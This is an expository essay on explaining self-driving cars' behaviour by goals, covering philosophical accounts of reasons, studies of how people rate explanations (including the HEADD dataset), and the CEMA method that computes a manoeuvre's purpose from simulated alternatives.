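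Malle and Maartje de Graaf applied the theory to machines in 2017. According to Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they argued that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. They concluded that autonomous systems should explain themselves in those terms, which for an intentional action usually means giving reasons. Miller agrees that meeting such expectations can improve people's interactions with machines.

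The argument is convincing about what people expect, but a vehicle's behaviour should be explained by reasons only if the system has something for those reasons to describe. If a planner scores collisions and travel time, the explanation can report which score decided the action. Any reason given for the behaviour of a network that only imitates drivers would have to be made up, and people's readiness to accept reasons would make it more persuasive.

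### Why a goal still explains when the road is closed

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2010) argues in *Causal–explanatory pluralism* that purposes explain well because goals tend to stay the same when circumstances change, even though the way of reaching them may have to change. Someone who knows the goal can therefore predict behaviour in situations they have never seen.

Suppose a car takes a passenger home every evening by turning left at a church and crossing a bridge. One explanation of the left turn is that the stored route lists it. Another is that the car turned left to get home. If workers close the bridge one evening, the passenger cannot predict from the stored route what the car will do next, but can predict from the goal and a map that it will drive to the next bridge and still arrive at the same house.

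The passenger can be surer of the destination than of the path, because the car's goal is enough to predict the destination, but predicting the path also requires knowing what the car believes. If it has received news of the closure, it will go straight on at the church. If it hasn't, it will turn left as usual, meet the barrier and turn back.

Psychologists call this pattern equifinality. Malle (2005), in *Three Puzzles of Mindreading*, describes it as the principle that intentional agents try another path when one fails. He lists it among the cues infants use to learn to tell intentional from unintentional behaviour, somewhere between 9 and 18 months of age. If a car finds a detour, people have good evidence that it is pursuing a goal.

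Lombrozo's experiments suggest that thinking in terms of purposes also changes what people count as a cause. On one theory, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. On another, a cause must be physically connected to its effect. Lombrozo's participants relied largely on the first criterion when they viewed an event as serving a purpose, and on both when they viewed it mechanistically. Suppose a technician repairs a fault that would have disabled a car's brakes, and the car later stops for a child. The technician transmitted no force to the brakes, but without the repair the car would have hit the child. Someone thinking about what the brakes are for should be more willing to call the repair a cause of the stop than someone thinking about how the brakes work.

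Suppose NVIDIA's steering network, which learned from recordings of human drivers and had no destination, steers a car along the same road and over the same bridge every evening. A neighbour might say that the car is going home, and will predict its route correctly as long as the bridge stays open. If workers close the bridge, the neighbour will expect a detour. But the network can only steer as human drivers did when the camera image looked similar, and the recordings may not include any closed bridges. Even if it turns away from the barrier, nothing in it would direct the car to the house by another route.

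Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, draws a similar distinction, arguing that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. Supervised learning, the method used for NVIDIA's network, trains a system to reproduce the right output for each input. Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, so it can learn to choose an output because of the situations that output will lead to later. The training method is only a rough guide to whether a vehicle will find a detour. An imitator that has learned from many detours and receives route commands may reliably find its way round a closure, while a network trained by reward may fail in situations that its training did not cover.

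### Three things that "the car's purpose" can mean

When people speak of a car's purpose, they may mean what its designers wanted, the objective that the software optimises, or the goal that an observer attributes to the car. In a well-designed car in ordinary traffic, all three may agree. *Plan-R1* showed that imitating planners copied a human driver's speeding. In that case, the designers presumably wanted lawful driving, but the objective was to stay close to the recorded path, and an observer would probably have said that the car was in a hurry.

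Even when a planner has a written reward, a car's behaviour can differ from what its passenger expects and its designers want. Imagine a car that waits at a crossing because its software predicts that a man reading his phone at the kerb may step out. The reward has no component for politeness, but the passenger thinks the car is being polite. When the man looks up and waves the car on, the passenger expects it to go, as a polite driver would, and the designers would want it to go. But the software does not recognise the wave, so waiting still has the highest score and the car does not move.

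Each meaning calls for different evidence. Someone can learn what the designers wanted by asking them or reading their specifications. An engineer can learn the objective by reading the reward or the training target, although a trained network may not have learned to pursue its training target in every situation. A researcher can judge an observer's attribution by checking how well it predicts the car's behaviour. If a taxi company's app displays "waiting to keep everyone safe", the message may honestly describe the company's aims, but it may not describe the calculation that kept the car at the crossing.

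### Whether a machine can act for a reason

Suppose a car brakes for a plastic bag that its software has labelled a child. Philosophers distinguish three kinds of reason that might apply to such an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, and Othello has none for killing her. A motivating reason is the one the agent acts on, which for Othello is her supposed infidelity. An explanatory reason explains why the agent acted, and here it is the fact that Othello believes she was unfaithful. In the car's case, there is no child to justify braking, and the wrong label explains the braking, but it is disputed whether anything motivates the car.

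Constantine Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone does something from the reasons for which they do it, which are considerations they take to favour doing it. Someone who visits the doctor because they keep oversleeping goes for that reason, but someone who misses a lecture because they overslept does not miss it for that reason. There are reasons why robots behave as they do, since their programming gives them certain responses and their surroundings trigger those responses. Sandis asks whether robots can also act on considerations that they take to favour their actions.

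Sceptics think a machine cannot have reasons of its own. *Machine Intentions* describes the intuition that a robot's design completely fixes its purpose, so that what a Mars rover does is an extension of its makers' agency. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses the view that a programmed robot may have thoughts that "look or sound like reasons" but makes its choices only because its programming leads it to. If the sceptics are right, when we say that a car "stopped to protect the pedestrians", the purpose belongs only to the people who built it. This view is harder to apply to trained networks, because engineers choose the training target and the examples without specifying what the network will do in each scene. But a network doesn't gain reasons of its own just because its makers failed to foresee its behaviour.

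Dennett would regard the sceptics' question as misplaced. He defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The prediction is the same whether they call these states beliefs or "belief-analogues or information complexes or Intentional whatnots". His definition defends the way people ordinarily talk about cars, but it doesn't make such talk an accurate description of the software.

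According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, when the philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries believed that reasons could not be causes. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson replied that people often have several reasons for an action but act on only one of them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains. For example, a driver might have two reasons to turn into a side street: to avoid traffic and to pass a friend's house. If she turned only to avoid traffic, then on Davidson's view, that reason caused the turn and the other did not.

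Engineers can use Davidson's view to check an explanation by purpose. Suppose a car stops at a crossing where there are pedestrians and a red light. Either would justify the stop. To find out which one the car acted on, an engineer can remove the collision score from the planner, then restore it and remove the traffic-light rule, checking each time whether the car drives on. If it drives on only without the collision score, the stop is correctly explained by "it stopped to avoid hitting them" rather than "it stopped to obey the light". If either the score or the rule is enough to stop the car, it will stop in both tests, and the engineer will have to remove both together.

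To explain an action, a reason must do more than cause it. Speaks (2004), a guide to *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, ends with deviant causal chains, in which a reason causes the right behaviour in the wrong way. Suppose predicting a collision overloads the car's computer, and a safety timer responds to the overload by applying the brakes. The prediction causes a stop that prevents the collision, but the car does not stop in order to prevent it. For that explanation to be true, the prediction must lead to the stop through the planner's comparison of possible paths.

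Someone can also accept that reasons are causes but deny that cars have reasons. Davidson (2001) stresses in *Essays on Actions and Events* that people rely on a standard of rationality when they attribute beliefs and desires. A sceptic could say that a planner's scores and predictions are too few to meet that standard.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a reinforcement learning system may reasonably count as acting for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search through possible futures. IGP2 does this, but NVIDIA's steering network does not. *Against Coercion* (2026) instead requires a capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons, which IGP2 lacks, but adds that current language models arguably already have some of this capacity. If Semler (2025) is right in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity could act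 for moral reasons without being conscious, then consciousness does not settle the dispute.

### Whether people who say "it wanted to" mean it

Dennett's definition allows people to ascribe beliefs to a car without thinking that it really has them. But if ascribing a belief to the car means believing that the car has it, nobody can sincerely do so without taking the car to have a mind, at least in that respect. Someone who says "the car thinks that's a pedestrian" without believing it would then be speaking loosely, or assuming it in order to predict what the car will do.

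Different people can therefore mean different things by the same sentence. A passenger may mean it literally. An engineer may mean that the detector's output was "pedestrian". A parent may be playing a game in which the car is a character. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may find the assumption useful without having any view about the car's mind. Psychologists who study how people attribute mental states to robots and cars have to allow for these differences, because a questionnaire that records only the sentence cannot capture them. The differences may also matter on the road. A passenger who takes the sentence literally may expect the car to understand a wave, while the engineer knows that the detector's output does not show whether the car will even detect one.

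### Questions that theory leaves open

Philosophy may not give a single answer to whether a car has goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a chosen frame of reference. For example, the answer may depend on where people draw the system's boundary. NVIDIA's steering network has no destination, but if it received route commands from a navigation program, the two together could find a way round a closed bridge. Someone who says the car is going home should therefore say which system they mean.

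The psychological claims still need to be tested with cars. Malle studied how people explain human behaviour, and Lombrozo's account gives a reason to expect that knowing a car's purposes will help people predict what it will do. But passengers may already guess most purposes correctly, in which case hearing them would add little. To test whether it helps, researchers would have to explain the same manoeuvre to some passengers by its purpose and to others by its causes, then ask both groups what the car would do if the road were closed.

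## Experiments in which people explain a car's behaviour and rate the explanations

People who don't think of a driverless car as having goals may find an explanation by purpose odd, or even dishonest. Psychologists have studied this by showing people the same behaviour from a human and from a machine, then comparing how they interpret it. The Edinburgh researchers also asked one group to explain what a car did and another to rate those explanations.

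### Rating the same manoeuvre with and without a driver

In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) showed 49 people pictures of a car in eight situations, each with a short written description. Four involved giving way to a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user at a crossing, two involved another car in a car park, and two involved charging. Twenty-six people saw a driver behind the wheel, and the other 23 saw nearly identical pictures with no driver.

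Participants used seven-point scales to rate how intentional the car's behaviour was and how plausible various causes were, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event and something in the car's surroundings. The average intentionality rating was 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The plausibility ratings differed significantly in only three of more than fifty comparisons. Participants also rated some of the driverless car's behaviours as more intentional than others, so they weren't just giving a machine the middle score every time.

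However, they agreed less about the driverless car. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when people's ratings separate the eight behaviours in the same way and near 0 when they don't. For intentionality, it was 0.96 with a driver and 0.80 without. Both values seem high because they measure the reliability of the whole group's average. Converted with the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the agreement between two individuals is about 0.5 with a driver and 0.15 without. Two people watching a driverless car at a crossing may therefore disagree about whether it acted intentionally, even if a crowd would on average judge it much as they would judge a human driver.

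Participants disagreed most about what the car was reacting to. When they rated whether something in the surroundings had caused the behaviour, group agreement fell from 0.64 with a driver to −0.10 without one, which amounts to no agreement. Agreement about goals fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. These figures are rough because the groups were small, but they fit Malle's view that observers infer desires more easily than beliefs. They also suggest that people may need to hear what a driverless car detected more than what it was trying to do.

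The averages may also have been similar partly because of how the study was run. Four of the 23 people in the driverless group said they had not noticed that the car had no driver. If they imagined one, their answers made the two groups look more alike. The questionnaire also listed possible goals, and people may have called a conscious goal plausible even if they would never have mentioned it themselves.

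### How people explain what robots do

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) had already used this method with 90 students, who saw either a person or a humanoid robot doing things in a kitchen, such as mopping the floor or burning a cake. The average intentionality rating was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. Group agreement was almost as high for the robot (0.97) as for the person (0.99), but was noticeably lower for the driverless car. A humanoid body may make a machine's actions easier to interpret, though the two studies also used different behaviours.

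Both studies offer weak evidence that people are less likely to see a machine's mishaps as accidents. Students rated the plausibility of a conscious goal at 2.5 out of 7 on average when the robot broke a glass, and 1.6 when the person did. In the car study, undesirable behaviour got an average intentionality rating of 3.71 without a driver and 2.97 with one. Perhaps people assume that a machine does only what its makers programmed it to do. The car result is less certain than its p-value of 0.014 suggests, because the test treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people. If the pattern is real, a driverless car that fails to give way may seem more deliberate than a human driver who does the same.

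Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle (2019) analysed the wording of people's own explanations of robot behaviour, a method that doesn't require researchers to suggest a goal. Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that this work and the kitchen experiment suggest people spontaneously explain robots with the same folk-psychological tools they use for humans. These tools include the reasons, causes and causal histories in Malle's theory.

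This does not show that people believe robots have minds. As Thellman and colleagues point out, people watching a cartoon understand that Donald Duck is angry without thinking that he exists. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) notes that few studies of human–robot interaction have set out to test whether people believe robots have minds, and that de Graaf and Malle's was not explicitly one of them. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found considerable diversity in how researchers describe and investigate the subject, which makes it hard to combine the wider literature into one answer.

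People also differ in how much mental ability they attribute to the same machine. Thellman and de Graaf report a survey in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a robot by moving a ball while it looked the other way. Nineteen percent explained the robot's next action by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although robots arguably don't form beliefs about other minds. These people were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. A pedestrian who makes a similar assumption about a car may step into the road because they expect the car to know what they are thinking.

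### Fourteen driving scenes and four questions

Gyevnar and colleagues animated 14 driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, with one car in blue. They designed some scenes around safety and others around comfort or saving time. In one, a ball rolls onto the road from behind a truck, and the blue car brakes sharply as a child appears. In another, the blue car overtakes a slow vehicle that is probably looking for a parking space.

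In the first study, 54 people in the United States each explained seven scenes. They were told where the blue car was going, then given four prompts for each scene, which they could answer in any order.

| Prompt | Wording (in part) |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Describe the actions of the blue car" |
| Teleological | "why the blue car took these actions over different actions" |
| Mechanistic | "how the blue car was influenced in the scenario" |
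| Counterfactual | "changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions" |

The researchers published the answers and other people's ratings as the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions). After discarding unusable answers such as "I don't know", they had 1,347 left, including 361 descriptions. The counterfactual prompt produced the fewest usable answers, about 21 per scene compared with 25 for the teleological prompt, because some people couldn't think of a change that would make the car act differently. They struggled most with the scenes in which a car slowed for a tight bend and a car braked to merge behind a truck.

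People often didn't keep to the mode that the prompt asked for. For example, one participant wrote that the car "saw the crossing and slowed down" and then that it stopped for the pedestrians to cross. The researchers class seeing the crossing as a mechanistic cause and letting people cross as a purpose. By their count, 719 of the 986 answers to the last three prompts (73%) contained at least two modes. They counted a mode as present if later raters gave it an average of at least 3 out of 5, so the exact percentage depends on this method. They also used two scales for mechanistic content and don't say whether an answer that scored well on both counted as having one mode or two.

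They also searched the 361 descriptions for phrases that suggest a purpose and found at least one in 138 of them (38%), although the prompt had asked only what the car did. They take this as evidence that people naturally adopt the intentional stance even when just describing behaviour. However, the search was crude. The phrase it found most often, by far, was "wait to". It also included "have to", so it would have counted "it had to stop because the lane was full", which gives a cause. It would also have missed "it stopped so that the child could pass". The participants knew the car's destination and were answering a question about its goal at the same time, which may have led them to mention purposes more often.

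Even if the true percentage is high, we may learn little from it about cars in particular, because a blue car seen from above is similar to a simple geometric shape moving on a screen. As Thellman and colleagues recount, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people attribute actions and intentions to such shapes.

### How a second group rated the answers

For the second study, Gyevnar and colleagues recruited 382 more people and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. They taught the raters about the explanatory modes, showed each rater one scene, and asked them to rate 13 answers to the teleological, mechanistic and counterfactual prompts. Five to seven people rated each answer.

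Raters judged on a five-point scale how much each answer concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. The researchers call this perceived teleology. Raters used two more scales to judge how much the answer concerned the actions of other road users and how much it concerned the road layout or traffic laws. They also scored satisfaction, completeness and detail, which together make up perceived quality. In a separate question, they reported whether the answer let them judge when to trust the car.

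Answers to the mechanistic prompt scored 0.10 higher for quality than answers to the counterfactual prompt (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14), and answers to the teleological prompt scored 0.09 higher (0.05 to 0.13). The researchers do not state the unit. If it is a point on the five-point scale, the advantage is equivalent to one rater in ten scoring one point higher. If it is a standard deviation, the advantage is about half of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The advantage for trust was only 0.04, and the confidence interval for the teleological prompt included zero.

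The advantage in quality was fairly consistent across the 14 scenes and remained when the researchers accounted for the length of the answers. But quality varied much more among answers to the same prompt than between prompts. For the scene in which the car turns right and stops at a crossing, "It just followed the directions" had an average quality of 2.06, while another answer to the same teleological prompt, which said that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, averaged 4.8. Mechanistic answers about this scene varied just as widely, from 2 for "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" to 4.78 for one that described both the pedestrians and the sharpness of the turn. A designer would gain far more by making explanations specific than by switching from one mode to another.

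Asking people either why the car acted (the teleological prompt) or what influenced it (the mechanistic prompt) produced slightly better explanations than asking how the scene could have been different. The teleological and mechanistic prompts scored alike, so this comparison doesn't show that people prefer explanations citing purposes to those citing road events.

### What the counterfactual prompt asked for

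The counterfactual answers may have scored low more because of the prompt than because of counterfactuals in general. For the teleological and mechanistic prompts, participants had to explain the car's behaviour. For the counterfactual prompt, they had to change the scene so that the car would do something else, and were told that its new actions need not be the best ones. Raters then judged each answer as an explanation of "why the self-driving car behaved as it did". One participant wrote that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. This was a reasonable response to the prompt, but it wasn't an attempt to explain why the car stopped, and its average rating was 2.13.

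Gyevnar and colleagues chose this wording to elicit counterfactuals that remove the cause of an action and so do not mention its purpose. They predicted that people who think of the car as an agent would find these counterfactuals unsatisfying. The result is consistent with that prediction, but the experiment did not separately test counterfactuals that remove the action, which people might like as much as other teleological explanations.

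### Why answers that mention purposes scored well

The stronger evidence that purposes matter comes from raters' judgements of what each answer contained. Perceived teleology, meaning raters' judgement that an answer mentioned the car's goals, predicted both quality and trust better than any other feature the researchers measured. The researchers removed one feature at a time from their statistical model of quality and compared the fit using the Akaike Information Criterion, on which a lower score is better. The model fitted worst without perceived teleology, scoring 14,262, compared with 14,139 without road layout and traffic laws and 14,108 without the actions of other road users. The pattern held for all three prompts, so even a counterfactual answer tended to receive a higher rating if raters thought it mentioned the car's goals.

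However, both ratings in this correlation come from the same person, and a rater who likes an answer may score it generously on every scale, including the one for goals. Several people rated each answer in the HEADD data, so a better test would be whether one person's rating of how much an answer mentions goals predicts another person's rating of its quality. If the relationship remained strong, it could not be due to one rater's general good impression.

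The way the researchers divided the features also favoured teleology. They used one scale for purposes but two for mechanistic content, one covering other road users and the other the road layout. Removing only one mechanistic scale lets the other account for some of the ratings. Removing both would be a fairer comparison. It would worsen the fit at least as much as removing either alone, and might worsen it more than removing perceived teleology.

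Another possible reason is that the researchers told the writers where the blue car was going, but showed the raters the video without this information. An answer such as "it moved over to reach its exit" therefore gave raters new information, while an answer about a slow truck described what they could already see. Passengers in a driverless taxi know their destination, so hearing it again would probably impress them less. They might still value hearing a purpose they could not guess, such as making room for an ambulance they had not noticed.

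Neither study compared explanations that cite a purpose with explanations of the car's software. The mechanistic prompt and scales were about events on the road, and participants did not rate saliency maps or lists of SHAP scores. Gyevnar and colleagues criticise the reliance on SHAP and suggest that explainable AI for autonomous systems might benefit from prioritising teleological explanations. They may be right, since most passengers would struggle to use a list of input scores, but their ratings do not test that claim. Researchers would need to show people the same manoeuvre explained by a purpose, a road event or a saliency map and compare the responses.

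The ratings also don't measure whether any explanation was faithful. Participants explained what they saw in an animation, not the decisions of a particular AI model. The researchers acknowledge that people's preferences might change if they knew more about the model driving the car. If a real car's planner had stopped the car because of the painted stripes, the explanation "to keep the pedestrians safe" could still have scored 4.8.

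### What the words "self-driving car" changed

Gyevnar and colleagues' third hypothesis was that, for the same degree of perceived teleology, people would rate explanations of autonomous cars lower than explanations of human drivers. They rejected it because neither quality nor perceived teleology differed significantly between the two. The Bayes factors were 0.02, so the ratings were about 50 times as probable under a model without the difference as under a model with it.

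The researchers varied the label only for the people who wrote the explanations. Half of the writers read "self-driving car" and the other half read "car". The raters all answered the same questions, which referred to "the self-driving car". No raters judged explanations of a human driver, so the experiment could not show whether people would be more satisfied with an explanation if they thought a human was driving.

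The result does support the narrower conclusion that people who explained a "self-driving car" wrote answers with as much perceived teleology as people who explained a "car", and that the answers were about equally good. The contrast between the two labels may have been weak, though, because someone who reads only "car" while watching a rectangle move along a road may not picture a driver. To test the original hypothesis, researchers could give the same explanations to two groups of raters and tell one group that a human was driving.

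Petrovych and colleagues came closer to this design, since their raters saw either a driver or an empty seat. For most behaviours, the raters judged a goal about as plausible for the driverless car as for the human driver. But a passenger may accept that a car had a goal and still not be satisfied when a company offers that goal as an explanation.

This matters for one of Gyevnar and colleagues' practical conclusions, that designers lose nothing by explaining a machine's behaviour by its purposes. If raters do respond differently to humans and machines, designers would want to know before adopting such explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that these explanations can mislead. Saying "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may encourage people to think of the car as human, with effects that are hard to predict. After a crash, a company might use such language to draw attention away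 from its engineers.

### A simpler task in which people preferred counterfactuals

In earlier experiments, people often preferred counterfactual explanations. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) told some participants about an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, using facts such as their weight, how much they drank and whether they had eaten. Other participants read about an app that works the same way but uses unfamiliar terms, and judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. Each of the 177 people saw 16 decisions with explanations. Some received causal explanations, for example that a woman was under the limit because she had drunk little. Others received counterfactuals, for example that she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more.

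People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without any explanation. They were right about 66% of the time for the alcohol app and 56% for the chemical app, compared with 50% for guessing. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy, although Gyevnar and colleagues describe counterfactuals as better for prediction as well as satisfaction.

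A second experiment asked people whether they would be prepared to drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had received counterfactuals made somewhat more accurate decisions overall. They did better when the person was under the limit or the chemical was safe, but people given causal explanations did better in the other cases. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation may be more powerful when it explicitly mentions the bad outcome. Counterfactuals do this in the safe cases ("she would have been over the limit"), and causal explanations do it in the unsafe ones ("she was over the limit because").

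For driving, this idea favours counterfactuals that remove the car's action, which the HEADD prompt did not request. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" mentions the bad outcome, whereas removing the pedestrians leaves no collision to mention. People might therefore learn more from hearing what the stop prevented, though neither experiment tested this.

Gyevnar and colleagues propose that counterfactuals did well with the alcohol app because it applies simple rules, and changing one fact is enough to show how a simple rule works. They think a car in traffic is complicated enough for people to treat it as an agent and want to hear its reasons. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than the complexity of the system. Celar and Byrne wrote pairs of explanations with matching content, which differed mainly in whether they used "because" or "if". In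 HEADD, people answered different questions in their own words, and the counterfactual answers were longer and more complex.

The scores for the mechanistic prompt also fit this proposal poorly. If people were dissatisfied with counterfactuals because they wanted the car's reasons, they might be expected to prefer answers about its purposes to answers about influences on the road, but the two scored equally. Many of the mechanistic answers may have mentioned purposes too, which would have narrowed any difference. A more direct test would use matched explanations of the same stop, one with "because", one with "if" and one with "in order to". Researchers could tell some participants that a simple emergency brake had stopped the car and others that a full self-driving system had. If complexity matters, the "in order to" explanation should score higher relative to the other two when participants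 are told about the self-driving system.

Celar and Byrne's first experiment also shows why high ratings are not enough to establish that an explanation helps people predict what a car will do. The HEADD raters never had to predict anything, and Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations by purpose may feel more satisfying without helping people predict the car's behaviour. They could test this by showing people the scene with the ball, explaining the braking, and then asking what the car would do if the ball rolled out where no truck blocked the view. Other researchers have since asked people in cars and simulators similar questions.

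### Online raters and passengers on the road

HEADD raters gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that mentioned more causes. They were reading at leisure after watching a short video, whereas a passenger may hear an explanation while the car is still braking. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that explanations demand more mental effort when they come during or shortly before a manoeuvre, and recommends focusing on the most important cause. A company that used the HEADD ratings to choose its wording might therefore produce explanations too long to use on the road.

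*X-Blocks* examines how people phrased the explanations in the driving-video dataset that Kim and colleagues used to train their model. Zadeh and colleagues had language models sort these explanations into 32 driving contexts, and the results matched human labels 91% of the time. They found that people use a limited set of sentence patterns and express causes differently depending on the context. The categories are driving situations rather than explanatory modes, so the study does not replicate the HEADD study. The variation between contexts is still a reason to collect ratings for more than 14 scenes, because a wording that suits a crossing may not suit a motorway exit.

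The sample also limits how far the HEADD results generalise. All participants lived in the United States, and Gyevnar and colleagues point out that attitudes to autonomous vehicles vary between cultures. Most participants also had a driving licence, so they could easily guess why a car might slow down. The researchers suggest that people may prefer other kinds of explanation in less familiar settings, such as warehouse management. Passengers who have never driven might also prefer other kinds.

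The dataset also contains answers that the researchers collected but did not analyse. Before seeing any explanations, raters said how much an explanation would help them understand the car's behaviour and why they might ask for one. Possible reasons included being surprised, wanting to check that they had understood correctly, and wanting to know what the car would do next. Researchers could use these answers to check whether people who want to predict the car's behaviour value explanations that mention its purpose more than people who just want to know what they missed do.

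## Computing a purpose from simulated alternatives

The people who explained the animated scenes had to guess what the blue car was trying to do. A program with access to the car's planner can instead calculate what an action achieved by simulating futures with and without that action. CEMA, the Edinburgh group's explanation program, does this for the IGP2 planner's decisions.

### How IGP2 decides to change lanes

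In one of the scenes that Albrecht and colleagues used to test IGP2, the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane and needs to go straight on past a junction. Vehicle 1, ahead of it in the left lane, cuts in front and begins to slow down. The ego vehicle then moves to the left lane.

Before choosing this manoeuvre, IGP2 estimates where vehicle 1 is going. It assumes that every driver has one of a few possible goals, such as the exits from the visible stretch of road, and drives fairly efficiently towards it. For each goal, it calculates two rewards. One, r̂, is for the best possible route from where it first observed the vehicle. The other, r̄, is for a route that begins with what the vehicle has actually done and then continues as well as possible. The probability of the goal is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by

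L = exp(r̄ − r̂)

If the vehicle's behaviour so far makes sense for a goal, the two rewards are nearly equal and L is close to 1. Suppose that moving right and slowing down lowers vehicle 1's reward by 0.2 if it is turning right, but by 2 if it is going straight on (both numbers are invented). L is then about 0.82 for turning right and 0.14 for going straight on. If the two goals were initially equally likely, the probability of a right turn rises to 86%. IGP2 thus predicts what other drivers will do from their purposes, much as a person taking the intentional stance would.

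The planner then simulates its own possible manoeuvres. Before each simulation, it samples a goal and a path for every other vehicle, using the probabilities it has calculated. It usually picks manoeuvres that scored well in earlier simulations but sometimes picks ones it has tried less often. Each simulation ends in a reward, which the planner uses to update the scores of the manoeuvres that led to it. In the original tests, IGP2 ran 30 simulations every second.

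### Comparing futures with and without the action

When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA works out the purpose in four steps:

1. It goes back to the moment just before the lane change.
2. It simulates the traffic from that moment many times (100 in the main tests). What the vehicles do varies from one simulation to the next.
3. It marks each simulation y = 1 if it contains the lane change and y = 0 if it doesn't, and records the reward components, which include travel time, acceleration and collisions.
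4. For each component, it subtracts the mean without the lane change from the mean with it.

If r_c is the value of component c, the result is

w_c = mean(r_c | y = 1) − mean(r_c | y = 0)

CEMA ranks the components by the absolute value of w_c, and a separate program turns the result into an English sentence. Gyevnar and colleagues based the method on a theory by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas about how people choose which causes to mention. According to this theory, people imagine alternatives similar to what happened and pick out whatever tends to vary with the outcome.

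The alternatives have to include unlikely behaviour, but IGP2 gives some goals and paths of other vehicles a probability close to zero. CEMA therefore evens out the probabilities slightly. If there are d options and one has probability θ, its new probability is (θ + α) / (1 + dα), where α was 0.1 in the main tests. For example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.83, 0.085 and 0.085.

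The table shows eight invented simulations of the lane-change scene.

| Simulation (invented) | Vehicle 1 slows | Ego changes lanes | Time to goal (s) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 16 | 0.1 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 10 | 0.5 |
| 6 | No | No | 10 | 0.1 |
| 7 | No | No | 10 | 0.1 |
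| 8 | No | No | 10 | 0.1 |

The mean time is 10 seconds with the lane change and (16 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 11.5 seconds without it, a difference of −1.5. The difference for sideways acceleration is 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. Time has the larger absolute difference, so the explanation is "to reach the goal sooner".

### Finding the cause on the road

To produce a mechanistic explanation, CEMA searches for behaviour by other vehicles that makes the lane change more likely. It runs a separate set of simulations that start earlier, at the beginning of the ego vehicle's previous action, because the cause may have come before the lane change. It describes each vehicle by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is decelerating, whether it is slower than the ego vehicle and which manoeuvre it is performing. It records these features separately for the periods before and after the lane change begins.

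CEMA then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(lane change) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if not, and each b is a weight chosen by the fitting procedure. A large positive weight means the feature makes the lane change much more likely. In the invented table, the ego vehicle changes lanes in three of the four simulations in which vehicle 1 slows and in one of the other four. The odds of a lane change are therefore 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, a ratio of 9, so the weight for "vehicle 1 slows" is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If a vehicle's behaviour made no difference, its weight would be near zero. CEMA can use these weights to follow "to reach the goal sooner" with "because the car ahead is slowing".

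The real program gave similar answers for this scene. It ranked time to the goal as the main purpose and vehicle 1's slowing as a main cause. From the features before the lane change, it also identified the way vehicle 1 had cut in. When the passenger in the researchers' example asks why changing lanes saves time, CEMA answers that vehicle 1 will be slower. The answer is sensible, but the regression predicts when the car changes lanes, not how much time this saves. Something can predict lane changes without affecting the time saved. For example, the car might tend to change lanes whenever a lorry was nearby, even though the lorry wasn't delaying it.

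### How CEMA performed in simulation

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four scenes from the original IGP2 work: the lane change, a turn at a junction, the entry to a roundabout and a merge into a queue. Its answers matched the explanations that IGP2's developers had written for the same scenes. This is a reasonable check that the program works as intended, but it is not independent, because two of CEMA's five authors had also worked on IGP2.

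In a harder test, the researchers added two lanes to the road in the lane-change scene and raised the number of vehicles to 20. The regression then had 180 features, most of them irrelevant, but still identified the same main causes. The feature weights also changed little when the researchers varied the number of simulations from 5 to 100, and when they made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour steadily less accurate until every option was almost equally likely.

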